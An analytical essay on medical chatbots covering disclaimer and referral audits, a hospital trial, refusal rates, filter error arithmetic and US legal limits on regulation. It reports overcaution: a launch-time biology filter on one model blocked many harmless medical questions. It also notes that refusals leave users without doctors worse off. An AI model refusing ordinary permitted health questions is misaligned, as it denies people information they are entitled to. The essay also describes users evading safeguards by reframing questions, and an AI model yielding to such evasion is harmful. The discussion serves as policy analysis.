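Disclaimers have nearly disappeared, by the strictest count. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common health searches to 17 language models, three times each. They found disclaimers in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models.

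The 26.3% comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about three fifths of its disclaimers were in answers about mental health. The model almost never added one to an answer about drug safety (0.3%). The later decline is more convincing because it also occurred within individual companies. Google's rate fell from 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and OpenAI's fell from 16.5% for GPT-4 to zero for GPT-4.5.

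Sharma and colleagues counted a statement as a disclaimer only if it explicitly said that the model isn't a medical professional or can't give medical advice. "I suggest you consult your physician" didn't count, so a chatbot that sent every user to a doctor could be recorded as giving no disclaimers.

In audits that counted referrals, most answers advised seeing a professional. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 227 messages that patients had sent to online doctors, and 97% of the answers advised consulting a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models, including several from 2026, on 19 mental health cases. Each case had three versions, written as if from a clinician, a relative or the patient. Of 35,055 answers, 85% advised seeing a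 professional and 11% said that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified to give medical advice.

The drop to 0.97% is compatible with the 85% because the first figure measures disclaimers and the second measures referrals. The 11% measures something closer to what Sharma's team counted, but it doesn't show that disclaimers have come back, because mental health answers had more disclaimers than most in the earlier audit and the 11% averages very different models. Twenty-one of the 41 models gave a disclaimer in under 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%. Grok 4.3 included one in more than half of its answers to patients, although Grok 3 had included none in the earlier audit.

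These counts are also approximate. Flathers and colleagues used an AI model to do the counting, then checked 200 answers by hand. Human coders found a referral in 74% of those answers, while the AI model found one in 85%. Two people coding the same answer disagreed nearly a quarter of the time.

How often a chatbot gives a disclaimer also depends on the task. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of children's hip X-rays, GPT-4o gave a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in at most 11.7% of GPT-4o's answers about mammograms.

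A referral in nearly every answer may not help users. Reis and colleagues judged that about a third of their patients could start with self-care or safely wait, but three of the four models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3) still told most of those patients to see a professional. All four models used more urgent language for more urgent messages, so a user can learn something from "go to the emergency department" but very little from "see a doctor".

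### Whether people heed a disclaimer

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 adults, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Some answers were wrong and some had disclaimers. Participants said whether they trusted each answer, would follow it and would seek a second opinion. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants would seek a second opinion, depending on the scenario.

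Accuracy affected trust much more, with participants rating wrong answers about two points lower on a seven-point scale. They still missed some serious errors, as 27% accepted wrong advice about chest pain and 36% accepted wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision. Trust in the answers was not significantly related to past use of chatbots for medical advice or to confidence about health information.

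This is weak evidence about disclaimers, because the answers with and without them also differed in other ways. The disclaimers themselves varied, from "I am an AI and cannot diagnose" to a request to consult a provider. Researchers rather than clinicians judged which answers were accurate. A better test would show everyone the same answer and add one fixed disclaimer for a randomly chosen group.

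*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) varied a disclaimer's position and prominence in a survey of 52 people, who rated short texts on medicine, finance and AI. Neither made a significant difference. When the text had no disclaimer, people still rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 when it was in bold type. The question therefore probably measured something else, such as general caution.

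Some of Todkar's participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the information. The survey is too small to show whether that reaction is common, but if it is, a required disclaimer could make a bad answer more persuasive.

Telling people that advice comes from an AI may have a clearer effect. Reis and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged identical medical advice more critically when it was labeled as AI-generated. This isn't necessarily an improvement, because a general loss of trust would also lead some users with clots to ignore good advice. A useful warning would make people doubt wrong answers more than right ones.

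*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) suggests that presentation can help people tell good advice from bad. Community health workers in India followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers in clear-cut cases, but also 58.7% of its incorrect ones. With a version framed around the health department, they followed 90.5% of the correct answers and only 9.1% of the incorrect ones. The framing seems to have slowed them down. The estimate is imprecise, and the participants had health training.

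Cautious advice can also seem like no advice. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes interviews in urban India in which people saw a recommendation to rest as inaction. One interviewee asked why anyone would take time off work to see a doctor and go home without a tablet. A patient who thinks this way may reject a sound answer and look for a source that recommends a drug.

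All of these studies measured opinions or choices in invented cases, so they can't show whether a disclaimer gets a person with a blood clot to a clinic sooner.

### A cautious chatbot in a Chinese hospital

Chen and colleagues studied real patients for a month from June 2, 2025, working with a large public hospital in Sichuan. Patients there book directly with specialists, and visits last about nine minutes. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward.

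The researchers randomly selected 117 of the 179 physicians who saw outpatients during that month. When someone booked online with one of these physicians, a second random draw decided whether they received a chatbot link before the visit. Patients of the other 62 physicians never received the link. This let the researchers check whether physicians who saw patients with chatbot access began treating their other patients differently, and they found no sign of it.

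The chatbot ran on a widely used general-purpose model adapted for health. Its screen prominently displayed a reminder that the chatbot did not replace professional advice and that patients should follow their physician's recommendations. Patients had access to it for 5,828 completed visits and used it before 998 of them (17%). Most conversations consisted of one question and one reply.

The chatbot was cautious about antibiotics but recommended tests freely. It also attached cautions to 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine and 69.7% of its mentions of other drugs. What doctors then did moved in the same direction. Across 11,666 completed visits to the 117 physicians, the results were:

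| Outcome | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription (87% of visits) | 4.6 points lower | 27 points lower |
| Traditional Chinese medicine prescribed | 2.2 points lower | 13 points lower |
| Antibiotic prescribed | 1.5 points lower | 9 points lower |
| Any diagnostic test (23% of visits) | 2.7 points higher | 16 points higher |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | 1.2 points lower | 7 points lower |

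The middle column is more reliable because it compares everyone who received the link with everyone who didn't. The last column is valid only if the link changed nothing for people who ignored it, so that the whole difference comes from the 17% who used the chatbot. Dividing 4.6 by 0.171 gives about 27. That is a very large effect for what was usually a single exchange, and it applies only to people who chose to use the chatbot. They were more likely to be young, male, employed and new to the hospital.

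Patients probably influenced their doctors by telling them what they had read. In a survey after the visit, about 81% of those who had used the chatbot said they had mentioned it to the doctor. The changes in prescribing and testing occurred mainly among physicians who said they welcomed patients' own knowledge, and were largely absent among those who thought patients should strictly follow orders.

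About 83% of patients with access to the chatbot were very satisfied with their visits, compared with 86% of those without it, and 84.5% intended to comply fully with the doctor's advice, compared with 90%. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, so these differences are uncertain. Hospital records showed no clear change in whether patients bought their prescribed drugs or completed their tests. The lower intention to comply is still notable because the chatbot's screen displayed an instruction to follow physicians' advice.

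Doctors also thought these patients followed advice less but described their symptoms more clearly. Only 171 doctors responded, so most of the differences were too imprecise to rely on.

#### Whether the caution did any good

The experiment found no sign that the drop in prescriptions hurt patients in the short term. The only health-related outcome it measured was whether patients returned to the same hospital within two weeks. Return visits fell slightly, but the fall was only marginally significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers allowed for similarities among patients of the same doctor. The measure would also have missed patients who got worse and went elsewhere.

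Fewer prescriptions could well be an improvement in a hospital where 87% of visits ended with one, and where traditional medicines and antibiotics are widely considered overused. The same caution could do harm where patients tend to go without drugs they need. For example, someone with epilepsy who reads mostly about side effects might stop taking a drug that prevents seizures. The extra tests may find illnesses that doctors would otherwise miss, or they may be a waste. Total spending did not change significantly.

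Chen and colleagues attribute the results to the chatbot's cautious design, and the close match between its advice and the doctors' decisions supports this. But every patient who received the link had the same chatbot, and the comparison group had none, so the experiment can't separate the effect of cautious wording from the effect of having any chatbot. For example, a patient who learns that most sore throats are viral may decline antibiotics without reading any warning about them.

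Researchers would have to give some patients a less cautious chatbot to separate the two. Existing models differ enough for this. When Chen and colleagues sent patients' opening messages to six other models, 10% to 56% of each model's drug mentions were recommendations without any caution. All six recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the time.

Patients with the link were no more likely to miss their visit than those without it. This is mildly reassuring about whether chatbots replace doctors, but these patients had already booked. The result may not apply to people still deciding whether to make an appointment for something like a sore calf.

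One result suggests that advice may have lasting effects. From October to December, after the links had expired, the difference in prescribing had disappeared, but visits by patients who had received the link were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test. This result is only marginally significant, and some patients may have kept using other chatbots on their own.

### How often chatbots refuse

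Outright refusals of health questions are generally rare. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found none in 1,600 sampled answers, though some questions were potentially hazardous. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models in nine languages, and the highest overall refusal rate was 0.44%, for GPT-4o. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), 18 of 20 models answered all 610 mental health conversations. Claude Fable 5 refused three, and Claude Opus 5 refused ten, most of which were about psychiatric medication or came from people writing as clinicians.

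Claude Fable 5 was a large exception on other subjects when it first came out in June 2026. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that it refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 99.4% of a set of rare-disease cases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused almost none. The refused questions often weren't hard. Of the 258 licensing-style questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, the other three models all answered 215 correctly.

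These refusals came from a filter against biological weapons, not a rule about medical advice. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic had found in tests that the model could significantly help someone trying to make such a weapon. The company therefore blocked almost all biology questions at launch, knowing that many were harmless. In its own products, a blocked question was supposed to go to an older, less capable model. Okonkwo and colleagues, who connected to the model as a developer would, usually got an empty reply instead.

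Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules within two months. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer handoffs to the weaker model and says users will notice this when asking about symptoms or lab results. The episode shows that a filter for one danger can block people asking about something else, and that a company can correct its own rule quickly. The correction would have been harder if a statute had required the filter.

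#### Answers that leave something out

Refusal counts miss vague or incomplete answers. The best example comes from the mental health audit's questions about binge-eating disorder, for which the FDA has approved only one drug, lisdexamfetamine. Answers named the drug 92% of the time when a clinician described a patient with the disorder and asked for recommendations, but only 18% of the time when the patient asked.

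When patients asked specifically about medication, 79% of the chatbots' answers recommended the drug. But a person who doesn't know that a drug for the condition exists is unlikely to ask about it.

The models seem to have treated the drug as suitable for patients. Flathers and colleagues separately had many of the same models rate treatments from −3 to +3, and those that never suggested the drug to a patient unprompted still gave it an average of +2.2 for the patient's version of the case. Leaving it out may have been partly justified, because a chatbot should be more careful when the diagnosis is uncertain, and patients' messages often only described symptoms, while clinicians' messages always named the diagnosis.

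A chatbot answer that leaves out a prescription drug may do little harm if the patient sees a doctor who mentions it. Failing to mention a possible blood clot to a user with a swollen calf matters more, because without that warning the user may not see a doctor at all.

A high refusal rate is an unreliable indicator of safety. In *PsychEthicsBench* (2026), a test based on Australian mental health ethics, models that refused more often tended to score lower on the ethical quality of their answers, especially models specialized in mental health. If regulators rewarded refusals, they could favor chatbots that give less ethical answers.

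### Where refused users go, and who loses most

No study seems to have followed people after a chatbot refused to answer them. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models. Perla said customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards. Such customers can switch models easily. If a law made every major chatbot refuse, a person with a sore leg would have to choose between a search engine, a relative, a doctor and doing nothing.

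People who would go back to a search engine might lose little, since the control group in the Oxford experiment by Bean and colleagues chose the right level of care as often as people using 2024 chatbots. But Flathers and colleagues think refusing to discuss treatments is probably not the best approach when users can easily find the same information online, often on pages designed to rank highly.

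People with no good alternative to a chatbot lose the most from refusals. Reis and colleagues cite a survey showing that people without regular primary care are particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice. Being told to "ask your doctor" is useful to someone who has a doctor, but it gives people without one nothing they can act on.

Language may also affect how often chatbots refuse. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused none of 400 questions in English, but six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. These numbers are small, and the newer GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% of questions overall. But if the pattern persisted, it would affect people who probably have fewer health websites in their own language.

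Refusals probably also affect families dealing with rare diseases. Many of the cases that Fable 5 refused described children with inherited metabolic disorders, which most family doctors seldom see. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed the clinical role from the prompt, Fable 5 answered 104 of the refused cases and ranked the correct disease first in 39% of them. The other models did so in 21% to 28% of the full set. The 104 cases may have been easier than average, but even a modest chance of a correct lead would be valuable to a parent who has already seen several specialists without getting a diagnosis.

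However, the people who lose access to an answer aren't always the worst off. At the Chinese hospital, everyone in the chatbot group received a free link, but younger, employed patients were more likely to use it. Refusals wouldn't affect the older patients who never opened the chatbot. They need another kind of help, such as a nurse they can call.

### A worked comparison

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a painful, swollen calf after a flight, and 50 of them have a clot while 950 have a strain. Staying home with a clot causes 200 units of harm on average, and seeing a doctor unnecessarily for a strain causes one. All of these numbers are assumptions.

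Suppose also that 80% of those with clots and 30% of those with strains see a doctor after an ordinary answer. If the answer includes an urgent referral, the shares rise to 90% and 70%. If the chatbot refuses to answer, they are 60% and 30%.

| What the chatbot does | People with clots who stay home | People with strains who see a doctor | Total harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers | 10 | 285 | 2,285 |
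| Answers with an urgent referral | 5 | 665 | 1,665 |
| Refuses | 20 | 285 | 4,285 |

On these assumptions, the urgent referral does the least harm and refusing does the most. Where refusing ranks depends mainly on what people do afterward. If 44 of the 50 people with clots saw a doctor anyway, perhaps because they all had a nurse line to call, the harm from refusing would fall to 1,485, the lowest of all the options. If refused users did as well as those who got an ordinary answer, as the Oxford experiment would suggest for people with a search engine, refusing and giving an ordinary answer would each have a harm score of 2,285.

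An ordinary answer can also be the worst choice if it falsely reassures people. If it persuaded half of the people with clots to stay home, its harm would be 5,285.

Whether the urgent referral is better depends on how common and how serious the danger is. It gets five more people with clots to a doctor but causes 380 more unnecessary visits, or 76 for each additional clot seen. It is therefore worthwhile only if leaving a clot at home is at least 76 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. If the symptom were dangerous in only 10 of 1,000 people, and everything else stayed the same, the ordinary answer would do less harm than the urgent referral (697 against 893). A law that required urgent referrals for every ache would probably do more harm than one limited to clear danger signs.

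The example also assumes that people take an urgent referral more seriously than an ordinary answer. That may stop being true if chatbots attach one to every answer. If users with swollen calves became so used to referrals that they treated them like ordinary answers, the referrals would save no one and their harm would rise to 2,285.

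## Whether a rule can separate information from advice and be enforced

A legislature that wants chatbots to make urgent referrals only for clear danger signs has to define those signs, and anything else it forbids or requires, in terms a company can implement in software. Even then, a court may strike down the law, or Congress may override it.

### Five versions of the calf question

A user worried about a swollen calf could type any of these:

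1. "What are the signs of a blood clot in the leg?"
2. "Can a long flight make one calf swell up?"
3. "My left calf is swollen and sore after a nine-hour flight. What is it?"
4. "My left calf is swollen and sore after a nine-hour flight. Can it wait until Monday?"
5. "I think I have a clot in my calf. How many of my father's blood thinners should I take?"

Most people would call an answer to the first question information and an answer to the last one advice. A law could look for the line between them in at least three ways, and each puts it somewhere else:

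| Question | Is the answer substantive? | Does it fit one person's case? | Could it change how soon someone gets urgent care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signs of a clot | Yes | No | Only indirectly |
| 2. Flights and swelling | Yes | Not openly | Possibly |
| 3. What is it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Can it wait? | Yes | Yes | Yes, directly |
| 5. How many pills? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the user takes them and stays home |

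The word "substantive" comes from New York's original S7263. In Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), the lawyer Oliver Roberts criticizes the bill for never defining it. In ordinary English, any useful answer is substantive, so the word excludes little besides refusals and small talk. The bill is limited mainly by its other condition, that the same answer would be a crime if a person gave it.

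Roberts objects that this makes courts pretend a machine is a human. He is discussing the clause on lawyers, but the medical clause works the same way. The pretense leaves out facts that matter. Nobody prosecutes a cousin who says a sore calf looks like a strain, but a stranger who rents an office and charges $100 to say the same thing might well be prosecuted. A judge would have to decide which of the two ChatGPT resembles, and the bill gives no guidance. Yolin also expects the bill's effect to depend on what courts count as a "substantive" response and as the "practice" of a profession.

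Asking whether the answer is tailored to one person's case separates the second question from the third, in line with the usual distinction between information and advice. But a company can get around that test by having its chatbot talk about "people with these symptoms". The textbook question can also get a personal answer if ChatGPT has access to records of the user's earlier clot and mentions it. An inspector who saw only the question would wrongly classify that answer as information.

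A test based on urgency is better at finding the answers that can kill someone. But it is a poor basis for a ban, because the right answer to the fourth question ("No, have it examined today") is as much a judgment about urgency as the wrong one. The fifth question has the same problem, since the best reply, "Don't take them, and get the leg examined today", is personal advice about a drug and about when to seek care. Urgency works better as the trigger for a duty to refer.

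A legislature that still wanted a ban could limit it to one act, such as setting the dose of a prescription drug for a particular person. An inspector can recognize a number of milligrams more reliably than a "substantive" answer. Such a rule would prohibit answering the fifth question but not the other four. Users could get around it by asking what dose adults usually take, a figure printed in the drug's leaflet, but companies would know what the rule required of them.

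Rules about credentials draw the clearest line. Roberts would forbid chatbots from falsely claiming to have a license, falsely claiming that a professional has reviewed the answer, or using protected titles misleadingly. S7263-A later moved in that direction. An official can check whether a license number is real, but a chatbot could follow such a rule and still give a terrible answer to any of the five questions.

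### What a filter would block

Suppose a legislature settles on a definition of dangerous health questions, and a company builds a filter to block them. Suppose also that the company receives 100,000 health questions, of which 1,000 are dangerous and 99,000 harmless. The company can usually make a filter stricter, which catches more of the dangerous questions and blocks more of the harmless ones. All the rates here are assumptions:

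| Filter setting | Dangerous questions caught | Dangerous questions missed | Harmless questions blocked | Harmless blocked per dangerous one caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lenient (catches 80%, wrongly blocks 1%) | 800 | 200 | 990 | 1.2 |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly blocks 5%) | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 5.2 |
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly blocks 15%) | 990 | 10 | 14,850 | 15 |

Harmless questions are so much more common than dangerous ones that they make up about five of every six questions the middle filter blocks, even though that filter sounds accurate. Moving from the lenient filter to the middle one blocks about 26 more harmless questions for each extra dangerous one caught, and moving from the middle filter to the strict one blocks nearly 250 more.

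The number of harmless questions blocked for each dangerous one caught is (1 − *p*) × *f* ÷ (*p* × *s*), where *p* is the share of questions that are dangerous, *f* the share of harmless questions the filter wrongly blocks, and *s* the share of dangerous ones it catches. This ratio is very sensitive to *p*. If only one question in 1,000 were dangerous, the middle filter would block about 53 harmless questions for each dangerous one it caught. A broad legal definition of danger would lower the ratio by relabeling many ordinary questions as dangerous, without making anyone safer.

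About 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day. If each asked one question and 1% of the questions were dangerous, the middle filter would block nearly two million harmless questions a day and miss 20,000 dangerous ones.

At launch, Claude Fable 5's biology filter blocked a slightly larger share of licensing-exam questions than the strict filter's 15%, so that figure may not be too pessimistic. Medical advice would be harder to filter in one respect, because people disagree about what counts as advice. The human coders in the mental health audit often disagreed even about simple features such as referrals and disclaimers. This kind of disagreement limits a filter, because a company can't train it to follow the law more consistently than the people who label its examples.

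A filter is more likely to wrongly interrupt a longer conversation. One that wrongly stops 1% of harmless messages would interrupt nearly 10% of harmless ten-message conversations if its errors were independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%). Errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the share lower. Checking only the first message would reduce these interruptions, but the filter would miss a user who first mentions breathlessness in the sixth.

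These error rates are a strong argument against blocking but a much weaker one against referrals. If the same middle filter added a sentence about urgent care instead of refusing to answer, 4,950 people with harmless questions would get a warning they didn't need. That is a drawback, but they would still get the information they asked for.

### Users who get around the rule

People who want an answer will often rephrase the question, many without meaning to evade a law. They may ask on behalf of a friend, describe the case as an exam question or a scene in a novel, or say that they are nurses. Chatbots already answer differently based on such cues. For example, they named the binge-eating drug far more readily to clinicians than to patients. A company can train its model to ignore these cues, but a model that disregards every claim to be a nurse will also fail to help real nurses.

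S7263-A addresses this by excusing the operator when a user defeats the safeguards. That is fair to the company, but a court would have to decide whether a patient who wrote "asking for a friend" had defeated them.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with a suitable computer can run it privately. No company then sees the user's questions or can add a filter, and the user can remove many of the restrictions that came with the model. A state could regulate businesses that offer such a model as a service, but it has no practical way to supervise a private copy.

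A rule that some people evade can still help, because most people use a popular product without modifying it. Those who evade the rule are likely to include people who have already decided to change their own medication, and a ban would push them toward models that nobody monitors.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is speech

The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. OpenAI may make ChatGPT refuse health questions, but a state that orders it to do so may have to defend the order in court. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive that test.

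Courts have yet to settle whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticizes an early ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies, in which a mother blamed a chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which decides only whether a case can go ahead. The parties then settled, according to Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), so the case produced no final answer. The issue has come up again in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow is asking a federal court to reject OpenAI's free-speech defense.

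*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) bases its case on the right to receive information, whatever its source, and on the doctrine of editorial control, which the Supreme Court recently upheld for social media companies in Moody v. NetChoice. Barthold thinks AI companies exercise similar control when they choose training data and design guardrails.

The right to receive information seems the better argument for protecting health answers. It doesn't require anyone to believe that software has rights, because a person asking about a sore leg loses information when a state forbids the answer. The editorial control argument fits the rubrics that OpenAI's physicians use to reward some answers over others, but not an invented drug dose, which nobody at the company chose to say.

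The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* asks who is speaking when a chatbot talks, and whether the Constitution protects such exchanges at all. It argues that a chatbot, unlike a bookstore, can form a relationship with a child and encourage self-harm. That is a strong reason to treat some conversations differently, but it only weakly supports the claim that a list of blood clot symptoms is not speech.

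Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), told a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) in September that she thinks some of what developers do is expressive and some isn't. If courts agree, they will have to assess chatbot laws one at a time.

### What the Supreme Court has held about professional advice

If chatbot answers count as speech, two U.S. Supreme Court decisions largely determine what a state can do about them. The first, *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called NIFLA, concerned a California law on crisis pregnancy centers, which try to dissuade women from having abortions. The lower court had reviewed part of the law leniently because it concerned "professional speech". The Supreme Court refused to recognize that category, reasoning that a state could otherwise weaken a group's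 right to speak simply by requiring a license.

The Court accepted two situations in which professionals' speech gets less protection. A state may require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services. It may also regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech, as when it requires surgeons to explain an operation's risks beforehand.

In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Colorado law that forbade licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, had sued. The Court held 8–1 that the law, as applied to her, discriminated by viewpoint, because she could support a client's gender transition but couldn't help a client who wanted to avoid one. Colorado argued that it was regulating a treatment,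 but the Court replied that a state can't turn talk into conduct by giving it another name.

The justices sent the case back to the lower courts for much stricter review. They also rejected comparisons with two older kinds of law, licensing and malpractice. Licensing laws, they wrote, have traditionally set the qualifications for a profession rather than dictating its members' opinions. Malpractice law punishes bad advice only if the patient proves a breach of duty and an injury, which leaves more room for speech than a rule that punishes the words alone.

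#### What this means for a ban

NetChoice, a technology trade group, considers *Chiles* a direct warning to states that want to prohibit certain AI outputs. The argument is that an official has to read an answer to tell whether it breaks a ban on medical advice, so the ban depends on content. *Chiles* also rejected the view that a state may suppress advice because most experts currently disagree with it. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will affect other laws on medical practice. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* criticizes the decision for greatly shrinking the power to limit what professionals say.

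Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that Colorado let counselors argue only one side of a disputed question, whereas a ban on unlicensed diagnosis covers "It's a strain" and "It's a clot" equally. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately in *Chiles* that a law that restricts a subject without favoring a viewpoint would be a harder case. She thought such rules for doctors' and counselors' offices might not need the strictest review. Supporters can also quote the majority on licensing, since a law that keeps unqualified software from practicing medicine is about qualifications.

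But Kagan and Sotomayor are only two votes, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented, would probably be a third. The other six justices joined an opinion that treats strict scrutiny as the general rule for laws based on content, so a broad ban on medical advice from chatbots would be in serious doubt. The bans on AI therapy in the seven states Ruder lists may be tested first, because therapy, like the counseling in *Chiles*, consists almost entirely of talk.

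Other measures are safer from First Amendment challenges. The First Amendment has long excluded fraud from its protection, which helps laws against chatbots that claim to be doctors. Damages for careless advice resemble the malpractice suits that the Court contrasted with Colorado's law. Lyons's *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (2026) argues that companies can be liable for protected AI speech, depending on what the rule aims at and how much speech it would discourage. The original S7263 falls between a ban and a malpractice rule. An injured user would have to prove actual damages but not carelessness, so a company would have less room for honest mistakes than a doctor has under malpractice law.

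#### What this means for disclaimers and referrals

A required notice compels a company to speak, which can also violate the First Amendment. But courts apply a milder test than strict scrutiny to factual notices about a service. The test comes from *Zauderer*, an older case about lawyers' advertising, and allows such notices unless they are unjustified or unduly burdensome. It seems to cover a plain factual notice such as "This is an AI."

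But one of the two notices in *NIFLA* was very similar. Unlicensed pregnancy centers had to state that California had not licensed them as medical facilities and that they had no licensed provider. The Court found that the centers would probably win even under the milder test. The state had to show a harm that was real rather than hypothetical, and it had no evidence that women mistook the centers for licensed clinics. It had also written the exact words, required them in 48-point type at the entrance, and applied the rule to some centers but not to similar businesses.

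A state that required ChatGPT to say it isn't a doctor would face the same demand for evidence, and most ChatGPT users already know it isn't one. The studies of disclaimers would do little to support the state's case. The requirement would be easier to defend for role-playing sites, since White documented false license numbers on several of them. The notice-size rule in New York's S7263-A could also be open to challenge as an undue burden.

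A case now before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, may clarify the test. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law but warned that xAI might still win.

Referral requirements have some extra protection, because the Court said in *NIFLA* that it wasn't questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible". A crisis line's number is a fact, and a suicide warning has an obvious purpose. "Have a clinician look at your leg today" is a medical judgment about one person, so a state would have a weaker case for requiring it. A law that required a company to have a referral protocol but let it choose the words would avoid the government script that troubled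 the Court.

### The federal effort to override state laws

Congress can preempt, or override, even a constitutional state law. An agency can sometimes do so through regulations that Congress has authorized, but a president can't do so by decree. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts at preemption, none of which had produced a statute by the end of November.

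On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In a framework released on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. A draft House bill in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

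In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement doesn't bind courts the way a statute does, so judges could disagree with the commission. Such moves can still influence legislatures. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law based mainly on notices, before any court had ruled on the suits that xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the original act.

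The leading bill in Congress is now the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors, and their rules for businesses that deploy AI.

Most of the health measures would probably survive that, because rules such as a ban on posing as a doctor or a duty to refer suicidal users govern how a company deploys a chatbot. But OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, and a court that read "developer" broadly could put more of its conduct outside state regulation. A state law requiring OpenAI to report harmful health answers would be at greatest risk, since it is a form of incident reporting.

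The November elections made a sweeping override less likely. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and on November 19 Trahan published a description of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", meaning federal law would set a minimum and states could be stricter. Courts or an agency would then have to decide which law is stricter, which isn't obvious for health answers. A state that forbids chatbots to discuss doses and a state that requires them to warn about overdoses could each claim to protect patients more. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. President Trump could still veto one.

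### Who could enforce each measure

An enforcer needs legal authority over the company and some way to learn what its chatbot told people. The measures differ in who has the authority and what they would have to prove:

| Measure | Likeliest enforcer | What the enforcer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on medical advice | Licensing board or attorney general | The answer amounted to practicing medicine |
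| Ban on posing as a clinician | Licensing board, attorney general or FTC | The chatbot claimed a credential it lacked |
| Damages for bad advice | Injured user | The answer was careless and caused the injury |
| Premarket review | FDA | The maker intended a medical use |
| Notice that it is an AI | Attorney general | The notice was missing or hard to see |
| Referral on danger signs | Attorney general, or a user where the law allows | The user described the signs and got no referral |
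| Reports of harmful answers | FDA for devices, a state agency otherwise | The company left out incidents it knew about |

Licensing boards have experience judging what counts as practicing medicine. The Pennsylvania Department of State's petition against Character.AI came from its State Board of Medicine, and National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) calls the case a notable early test of licensing law against consumer chatbots. But boards mostly investigate individual clinicians. White reports that a Pennsylvania task force had been looking for chatbots posing as professionals since February, yet reporters found more in June.

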